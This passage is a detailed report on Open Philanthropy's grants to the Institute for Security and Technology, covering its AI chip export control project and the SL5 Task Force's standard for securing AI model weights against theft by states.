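# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Institute for Security and Technology

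## The grants on record

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in Oakland, California, that works on security problems raised by new technology. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a US grantmaker and by far the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety. In March 2025 it recommended a grant of $240,597 to IST, listed in its public database as "AI Chip Export Control Initiative" under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. This is the only grant to IST on the funder's public record. IST also credits Open Philanthropy with supporting a second project, the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, which writes security standards for AI laboratories, but the amount of that support is not public.

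The money on record funds work on enforcing export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The United States applies them to the most powerful AI chips. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, and Steve Kelly, its chief trust officer, lead the project. IST announced the project on 28 May 2025 in *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025). It aims to find out why compliance with the rules fails and to design an enforcement programme that several US agencies would run together, with help from partner governments. A memo followed in February 2026.

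AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers run thousands of them for weeks or months to train a foundation model, a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model with far fewer chips than training required. A government that wants to keep a powerful model from a rival must therefore guard both the chips and the weights. The export control project deals with the chips, and the SL5 Task Force deals with the weights.

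### The think tank and the funder

IST's revenue in 2016 was $55,050, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Institute For Security And Technology*. It was still called Technology for Global Security in February 2020, when the Hewlett Foundation awarded it $400,000 over two years. Hewlett's grant page, *Institute for Security and Technology*, describes it as "part think tank, part incubator" and a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington. By 2023 its revenue had reached $4,788,129.

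IST usually brings people from companies, government and research into a working group, then publishes a report with recommendations. It also runs exercises in which participants have to make decisions in an invented crisis. In 2025, according to IST's *2025 Annual Report*, its AI risk working groups had more than 30 members, and two simulations put policymakers and company representatives through scenarios such as a possible loss of control over an AI model. Reiner opens the report with a July exercise in which the industry participants waited for the officials to use the AI tools decisively, while the officials replied that industry had the experts. IST dates its work on AI and national security to 2017, but much of what it does has little to do with AI, including its work on ransomware in schools, the public catalogue of software flaws and the water supply of hospitals.

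Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of the money it directs still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. In 2023, Good Ventures paid for $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it did so because it was advising a growing number of other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Those donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. IST has updated its project page, *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, to thank Coefficient Giving, and either name on IST's website refers to the same funder.

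The word "recommended" has a legal meaning here, because Open Philanthropy generally does not pay grants itself. As Open Philanthropy described the procedure in 2024, its staff investigate an application and approve it conditionally, then send a formal recommendation to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The partner does the legal checks, decides whether to fund the grant, and transfers the money. Partners rarely refuse, so in practice Open Philanthropy makes the choice. Of roughly 200 grants that it conditionally approved in 2016, partners made over 98%, and the rest fell through because the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The arrangement makes Open Philanthropy's money harder to trace, since a tax filing may name the partner that paid. IST's list of supporters for 2025 includes both Coefficient Giving and the Silicon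 Valley Community Foundation, but the latter handles money for many donors, so its listing doesn't show that it paid a grant Open Philanthropy recommended.

### What the funder asked for

The chip grant came out of an open call for projects on AI governance. In the version that stood in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* invited applications in six areas:

- technical AI governance, which included controls on computing power and the protection of model weights
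- government policy, in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- policies that leading AI companies could adopt or be made to adopt
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong

A plan for enforcing export controls fits most naturally under government policy. The funder was clearly interested in chips too, since its seven examples of research worth funding included a study of the semiconductor supply chain and a paper called *Secure, Governable Chips*.

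Open Philanthropy required projects to bear on catastrophic risks from AI, such as deliberate misuse of advanced systems or loss of control over them, and ruled out governance work without major relevance to such risks. IST's announcement of its project instead focuses on "malicious actors", US national security and competitiveness. Although Reiner warns that the consequences could be devastating, loss of control does not come up. The two framings are compatible, since a funder worried about catastrophe and a security think tank may both want fewer chips in unaccountable hands, even if the think tank has older reasons for wanting this. But they can lead to different judgments about which violations matter most, and the public record does not show how IST made the case in its application.

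Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a short expression of interest, which it suggested should take no more than an hour. Staff judged it mainly on whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, and whether the applicant had managed similar work before and showed good strategic judgment. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours. If that succeeded, a grant investigator worked through the plan and budget with them. At that stage, staff also considered the project's own risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. For research, Open Philanthropy preferred projects at established institutions and gave think tanks as an example, which probably helped IST.

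First grants under the call were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed once there was evidence of success. IST's grant, $240,597 in total, is near the bottom of that range even if it covered only one year. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a somewhat larger grant from the same call, $443,732 over two years, awarded in April 2025 for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan.

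The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained in the final version of its *Request for Proposals* that it wanted more of its staff looking for critical gaps themselves and fewer sifting applications. IST may still be able to seek funding, because the funder told previous grantees to approach their grant investigator directly. No renewal of the chip grant is on record.

### The support without a figure

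IST wrote in its annual report that it incubated the SL5 Task Force "with support from Coefficient Giving". IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* shows that the task force is part of IST, so one would expect a grant for it to appear under IST's name. The published grants include no such entry.

The most likely explanation is that the funder does not publish all of its grants. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for AI safety work, Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants totaling about $400 million in 2025, and the total of its nonpublic grants in the field is unknown. Alternatively, one of the donors it advises may have provided the money.

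IST's accounts do not show the amount. IST received $9,279,924 in grants from non-government sources in 2025, compared with $3,270,371 in contributions the year before. A large SL5 grant would explain part of the increase, but so would money from other supporters on the 2025 list, including Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute, which also fund work on AI risk. IST does not break the total down by donor, so any figure for Open Philanthropy's share of its budget is a minimum.

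### How large the grant was

The $240,597 chip grant equals 6.7% of IST's 2024 revenue of $3,587,978, but only 2.5% of its 2025 revenue. The 2025 figure is unaudited and may include money for later years, because US nonprofits often book a multi-year grant in the year they receive the promise. IST spent $848,916 more than it took in during 2024, then took in about $4 million more than it spent in 2025, so a single year's percentage is only a rough guide.

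Open Philanthropy has made much larger grants to other Washington think tanks. In April 2025, a month after the IST grant, it recommended $11,510,081 over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. That is almost 48 times the IST grant, and it is general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit. The Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank, got $8,324,325 over three years for AI policy work, according to Good Ventures.

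Other funders have given IST larger sums than Open Philanthropy's published grant. The Hewlett Foundation gave it $1 million in both 2022 and 2023. IST announced the 2023 grant in *IST announces new partners, funding to advance the Future of Digital Security* (2023), along with $1 million from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's charity. IST reported that Newmark later added $3.2 million over two years for the project on hospitals and water. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mostly to work on existential risk, gave $400,000 in 2024, according to the copy of its records in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology*.

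| Compared with | Amount | Chip grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| IST revenue, 2023 | $4,788,129 | 5.0% |
| IST revenue, 2024 | $3,587,978 | 6.7% |
| IST revenue, 2025 (unaudited) | $9,681,574 | 2.5% |
| Open Philanthropy to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two years | $11,510,081 | 2.1% |
| Open Philanthropy to the Center for a New American Security, three years | $8,324,325 | 2.9% |
| Open Philanthropy to the Carnegie Endowment, two years | $443,732 | 54.2% |
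| Hewlett to IST, in each of 2022 and 2023 | $1,000,000 | 24.1% |
| Newmark to IST for hospitals and water, two years | $3,200,000 | 7.5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to IST, 2024 | $400,000 | 60.1% |

Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*, which adds up US tax filings, reports $8.9 million in grants to IST between 2020 and 2024. Newmark, Hewlett and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which paid for work on open AI models, gave about $8 million of this, or 89%. So IST was already established and had other donors before Open Philanthropy made its chip grant.

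### The argument over influence

Open Philanthropy supports so many of the people who work on AI policy in Washington that its influence is now disputed. In October 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described how it was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. One critic in the article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing that matters. The complaint is that harms AI already causes may get less attention if one donor trains the advisers and also funds the think tanks that brief them.

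InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, calls the funder a "left-of-center grantmaking coalition". It also faults the announcement of the new name for leaving out Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. The objection that bears most directly on the IST grant comes from people who share the funder's fears about AI. They suspect that safety money spent on national security projects mainly helps the United States against China and benefits safety only mildly at best.

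Coefficient Giving responds that it is nonpartisan. It wrote in its call for proposals that it welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum" and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. IST has an Intellectual Independence Policy and names its supporters each year, except for some who ask to stay anonymous. The 2025 list includes Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, which have a commercial stake in AI rules that Open Philanthropy does not have.

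These replies deal well with the cruder charge that a donor dictates findings. A published grant worth a few per cent of revenue gives a funder little leverage over an organisation with this many other backers, though the missing SL5 figure weakens that argument somewhat. The replies deal less well with the concern that a funder can favour projects that share its outlook, without putting any pressure on authors. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their odds, and IST assumed in its announcement, before the research began, that enforcement of the chip rules should be stronger. A project asking whether the controls are worth enforcing at all would have had to seek funding under the same criteria or elsewhere, and no independence policy adopted by a grantee can change that.

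## The project on AI chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Chinese buyers still get them, often by having someone in another country buy them, which is usually called diversion. IST's project set out to explain why BIS has not been able to stop it.

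### How the chips get through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes two likely smuggling routes. In one, a shell company in a third country buys a modest number of chips from a reseller and ships them to China, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, which orders servers in bulk straight from the manufacturer, keeps some and sends the rest to China. In *Covert Compute* (2026), Kondi used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other restricted chips to universities.

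Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and news investigations alone document nearly 300,000, close to the low end of the range.

Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips may be a small share of Nvidia's sales, but on these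 estimates they are more than a small share of China's computing power.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud in one of the larger prosecutions. Prosecutors later said the case involved $390 million of server transactions, and CNAS counts it among its evidence of AI chip smuggling. American officials could not have made the arrests themselves, so any serious enforcement plan needs foreign governments to cooperate.

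BIS also has little money for the work. CNAS compared the bureau's $55 million annual budget for export enforcement with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably earned from just three reported cases. Congress has since raised the bureau's overall budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and set aside several million dollars for chip enforcement. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, more than double the 2025 budget of $191 million. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expects the bureau to lack resources even with that increase, and also identifies outdated technology as a problem.

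Money was not the obvious obstacle to acting against Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). US officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. According to press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and held off for months on adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It added the company on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive.

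### The February 2026 memo

In May 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology promised an enforcement framework intended for several agencies. BIS issues the licences, but the Justice Department prosecutes, and intelligence agencies are better placed to find out who really owns a shell company.

The project's first research output, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), came nine months later. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran, both IST staff, drew on discussions in an IST working group whose members they do not name. Most of the memo covers two events of January 2026: BIS opened a legal route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the House of Representatives voted to bring cloud computing under export controls. It mentions smuggling networks only briefly.

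The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, but far more powerful than the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. One estimate puts the difference at six times. Until January, BIS refused licences to export the H200 to China by default. It now decides case by case, under conditions that it published in the Federal Register (2026). Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

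Every shipment must also stop in the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that the chips match the licence application. The laboratory may test a sample. BIS presents the stop as a check on the chips' performance, but Tang and Tran point out that it also lets the government charge a 25% tariff on chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China.

Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimate Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s under the 50% cap. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, gives a similar maximum of one million.

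Sales also depend on Beijing, where regulators were reportedly approving imports selectively and making some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. Tang and Tran concluded that the H200 would help Chinese AI companies in the short term without creating the dependence on American hardware that was the ostensible purpose of selling it. In an early sign consistent with that conclusion, Nvidia left all Chinese data-centre chip revenue out of its outlook for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*.

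Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions once the chips had arrived. A buyer can move chips after import or use a shell company to hide its identity. China also deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an honest civilian buyer may still be doing military work. American inspectors have little power to investigate inside China. Mills reports that Commerce approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If accurate, this example supports Tang and Tran's doubts.

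A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in another country instead of importing them. Tang and Tran called this practice, known as remote access, "a path of least resistance". Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The two channels affect each other, so a government that tightens one may move the trade without reducing it. If Chinese firms can buy H200s, they have less reason to rent, since owning hardware can be cheaper and nobody can cut off access to it. If Washington restricts renting while some chips remain obtainable, demand shifts back to hardware and the pressure to smuggle grows. And if the United States polices its cloud companies more strictly than other countries police theirs, customers may switch to foreign providers.

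The working group discussed a "tiered cloud" as one option. Blackwell-class systems would form a separate legal category, with closer checks on customers and limits on where the systems could operate, while older chips and routine work would stay fairly open. Members thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the US government can attach conditions to chip exports. It would be harder for data centres in the United States, because foreign customers can use the chips there remotely without the chips being exported.

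Officials would also have to decide how much computing counts as suspicious. A developer could split a training run evenly across ten clusters, so officials would have to set the threshold at a tenth of the size they want to catch. Cloud companies would then have to compare customers' payment details, identities and hours of use to work out which small rentals belong together. Much of that scrutiny would fall on university researchers and start-ups who have done nothing wrong. Some members thought this risk was exaggerated, because ordinary projects use orders of magnitude less computing than the largest training runs, so the threshold could fall a long way before it affected them.

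Tang and Tran were more favourable to location verification, and Avellar explains how one version works. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip and measures how long the chip takes to respond. Because a signal's speed is limited, a short delay shows that the chip is nearby. According to the working group, early versions locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but near a border it can fail to show which country the chip is in. BIS could use the results to decide which chips to investigate, starting with those that had stopped responding or turned up in the wrong country.

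However, Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which do not include the H200. Even a version for the H200 would do little to help enforce the rules on licensed sales. Location checks can help detect smuggling, but the licensed chips are supposed to be in China, and the memo's hardest enforcement problem is determining who uses them.

Tang and Tran ended their memo by asking what the controls are for. The United States might want to slow China's technology in general, keep AI out of its military, preserve an American lead, or make China dependent on American chips. These aims require different rules. Selling H200s to China makes sense if the goal is dependence, but very little sense if the goal is to slow its technology. Tang and Tran do not choose among the aims, but officials cannot say whether the controls are succeeding without doing so.

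### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run are exempt.

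The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's January policy covers chips rated below 21,000 on the same scale. About 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold, far fewer than the thousands developers use to train a large model.

BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where it considers diversion unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

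The memo was largely right on its main point. Tang and Tran identified renting as the next big gap, and BIS closed it for foreign data centres by placing a condition on chip exports, a method the working group had thought feasible. BIS took the risk of splitting work between sites seriously enough to count "linked" data centres together, though unconnected sites might still each stay under the threshold. BIS also tightened controls on renting and shipping in a single rule, which is sensible if closing one channel pushes buyers into the other.

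Other parts of the memo match BIS's approach less closely. Tang and Tran wrote at length about monitoring what cloud customers do, but BIS based its restrictions mainly on where a customer's parent company is headquartered. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, but they need not monitor every researcher's workload. This spares most lawful users the loss of privacy that the working group feared, though a Chinese firm can still evade the check by using an intermediary.

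The memo also pointed to Congress as the body that would change the law on renting. For nearly twenty years cloud computing had not counted as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and the bill then needed to pass the Senate. It would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could write its November rule under existing law because the rule governs chip exports, but the bill still matters for data centres in the United States.

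Tang and Tran did not discuss Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which became a subject of dispute a few months later. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to such subsidiaries need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month lapse in enforcement, while Trump administration officials denied there had been a gap. BIS's January rule already kept a presumption of denial for these buyers, so the law was probably stricter than its enforcement. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, was sure that firms tied to China's military industry had gained computing power they could not have bought at home, and wanted Congress to investigate.

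The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Tang and Tran had noticed that coordination within the government was unsettled, and wondered whether the intelligence agencies should take a larger part in enforcement. Like most people, they did not foresee other departments taking over BIS's rulemaking.

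No public evidence connects the rule to IST's memo. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that it came just before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Restrictions on renting had by then been before Congress for years, and IST was one of many calling for them.

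### Whether the controls can work

Some critics think better enforcement would achieve little. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in April 2026 by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that a policy built on hardware no longer suits AI. Developers can get more from the chips they have by improving their algorithms. Despite the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Countries also benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models that need fewer advanced chips are often good enough for that. The grey market is also growing faster than the agencies that police it.

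CNAS had argued for stronger enforcement ten months earlier. Of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two were trained using Chinese chips, which suggests that foreign hardware mattered a great deal to Chinese developers. CNAS saw smuggling as a reason to repair the controls. It proposed that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands and that Congress reward whistleblowers. It expected fines to cover much of the cost, since several of the 2024 cases could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million. Avellar adds that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can beat it, as long as doing so is expensive.

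The disagreement is limited, because Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and its own proposals include thresholds on computing and checks on cloud customers. An American developer with more chips can also use the efficiency improvements that Chatham House describes. But CNAS's figures cover what Chinese developers had used up to 2025, and are little help in predicting what they will need once Chinese factories make more chips.

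Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms can use. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with an end to H200 licences, would raise the ratio to twelve. By 2030 the result depends mostly on Chinese chip production. If China expands production successfully, the American advantage would be fivefold under strict enforcement and threefold under a more permissive policy. If the expansion goes badly, strict enforcement would leave the United States seventeen times ahead. These scenarios rest on uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that enforcement can preserve an American lead for some years and cannot by itself hold China back for good. Tang and Tran left open which of these outcomes would count as success.

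CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Avellar's guide, share a funder with IST's project. Their agreement with IST is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from organisations with unrelated funding would be, though the shared funder does not make their figures wrong.

### The missing framework

Tang and Tran promised more from the project "later this year" (2026). On 29 November, IST listed only their memo and the original announcement in its export control archive. It had also published a statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and a staff interview in the summer of 2025, but it has not published the promised framework or a study of why compliance fails. IST may have briefed officials privately, but there is no public record of it.

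In the memo, Tang and Tran explain why end-use checks fail in China and how buyers get around limits on renting, but they don't examine how particular smuggling operations got past exporters and BIS. On cooperation between agencies, they mostly raise questions. CNAS had already proposed a joint team of Commerce and intelligence analysts in June 2025 to find smugglers and pass leads to BIS. The Megaspeed case would be a good test of any framework IST publishes, because a plan involving several agencies would have to specify who can continue an investigation when one of them stops.

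## The Security Level 5 Task Force

Export controls would do much less to hold back a rival government that could steal a finished model. The SL5 Task Force works to prevent such a theft. It began in March 2025, the same month as Open Philanthropy's chip grant.

IST's annual report credits Open Philanthropy with helping the project get started, but does not give the amount, date, or route of the funding. The money probably did not come from the chip grant, because both that grant's title and IST's announcement tie it to export controls. The project may also have had other backers. The task force thanks Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, for his contributions, and IST's 2025 list of supporters includes a donor fund of the same name. IST does not say what that fund paid for.

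### RAND's five levels

The task force takes its name from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). IST's annual report dates the study to late 2024, but RAND announced it on 30 May that year in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy.

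Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection needed against one class and includes everything required at the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure added at this level |
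|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
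| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises with the attackers' abilities because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

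RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The main difficulty is that AI companies sell access to their models over the internet. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company can keep its stored weights on an isolated network, but this does not protect the copies that serve customers. To protect those copies, RAND wanted engineers to develop hardware that would let people use the weights without being able to copy them. It also expected companies to need help from national security agencies. RAND had left out measures that depended on novel research, so the obstacle was mainly the time and money needed to build the defenses.

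Two years later, RAND was more optimistic about securing facilities that run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes an SL5 design for these facilities that includes one-way data links. RAND considers the design possible to build with proven technology. Training and research are harder to protect because far more people need to change the system and move data.

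### From the study to a standard

Philip Reiner led the task force with Lisa Thiergart, who had run a technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. They divided the participants into two tracks. In one, national security officials and executives from AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip companies identified obstacles and gave strategic direction. In the other, engineers and security researchers worked out the requirements in groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The task force had about 50 participants according to an early version of IST's project page, and more than 100 by the end of 2025.

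The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to operate at SL5 today.

The task force's main product so far is version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March. It has 43 controls, or security requirements, in 10 families. Three of the experts it thanks had also advised RAND: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The standard therefore draws on people who know RAND's reasoning well, but is not an independent check on it. It also thanks Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, but says that being listed does not imply endorsement.

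The task force wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue leaves many details for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance for a particular use, without replacing the original text. For instance, one control calls for a diverse set of technologies for certain components, but leaves each organisation to choose the components. The SL5 overlay applies this control to the devices that encrypt traffic between sites and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product would not be enough to expose the traffic.

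This format should make SL5 easier to adopt for organisations that already use the catalogue, but SL5 is not a government standard. NIST is developing its own overlays for AI, and its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes only that an organisation already has controls suited to systems of moderate importance. The task force instead starts from Impact Level 6, which the Defense Department uses for cloud companies that handle secret information, according to the task force's *SL5 Control Catalog*.

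Version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare and leaves most ordinary high-security work to existing standards and later versions, so a laboratory that met all 43 controls would still not be at SL5.

### What a laboratory would have to do

Under the network requirements, a laboratory would keep its most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger one that has no connection to the internet. Hardware would cap how much data could leave an enclave, so a thief who got past every other defence would still face a very slow download. Version 0.1 leaves the cap to each laboratory. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days to download. The cap only works if the model is much larger than the outputs that researchers need to take out. RAND's experts had disagreed about such limits. Some called them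 extremely useful, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate work.

The physical requirements draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. Any room with network access to protected models would need radio shielding, because spies can reconstruct data from the faint signals that equipment emits. Windows would be forbidden unless safety codes required them, and nobody could bring in a wireless device.

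Machine security would require the AI chip to protect its memory from the computer that hosts it. An attacker who took over the host could otherwise read the weights while the chip was using them. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection. Nvidia's security claims also exclude physical attacks, which a state might well attempt.

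The task force proposes five sensitivity levels for personnel, modelled on government clearances. Only staff at the highest level could enter a protected room without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. They would undergo background checks and interviews, and be rescreened every 13 months. A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the task force does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

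The supply chain requirements address hardware that an attacker altered before delivery. A laboratory would test a sample of its AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that their memory protection works and that they reject unauthorised software. It would also inspect critical components, using methods such as X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards.

### Why the work has to start early

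Chip companies have to include security features in a design before they send it for manufacture, and developing those features takes years. A laboratory that wants them in 2028 therefore has to persuade its suppliers well before then. It cannot add them to chips it already owns. Similarly, a building's shielding and continuous secure enclosure are best planned before construction. A company also needs time to set up a vetting programme and put enough staff through it.

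These delays matter because laboratories expect to build models that can do AI research. The task force considers a company close to fully automating that research, and cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. A rival state that stole such a model could gain a research workforce as well as a product. If a company waited until it had the model before ordering secure chips and buildings, the model would be exposed during the years when other states most wanted it.

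RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice about protecting research ideas. It recommends that any organisation that may eventually need the top two security levels plan its buildings, personnel programmes and supply chain checks now. Nevo also co-authored this study, so its agreement adds little evidence, but the point about construction and chip design hardly depends on expert opinion.

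### The task force after its incubation

Thiergart now appears to run the project outside IST. A 2026 listing, Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, describes her as a senior director at IST. But MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists IST as a former employer and calls her the chief executive of Security Level 5, "an AI Security Tech Lab she founded". MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, uses the page to recruit fellows to work with her team. The page does not specify whether the new organisation is a company, a separate nonprofit or a project under another body. In March, the standard described the task force as nonprofit.

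The task force's later funding is also unclear. Foresight, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, lists it under "AI for Security" but gives no amount. No record shows whether Open Philanthropy kept funding it after the incubation.

The standard has changed little. Its website lists an update on 4 June, still numbered 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). According to MATS, the team is working with leading laboratories on the next version and on mock SL5 data centres. This work is a more serious commitment for the laboratories than attending workshops, but it does not oblige them to run their own models at SL5.

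Most laboratories were far from SL5 when the project began. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few very advanced ones were starting on parts of SL4. She noted that none of this was public.

### Whether laboratories should meet SL5

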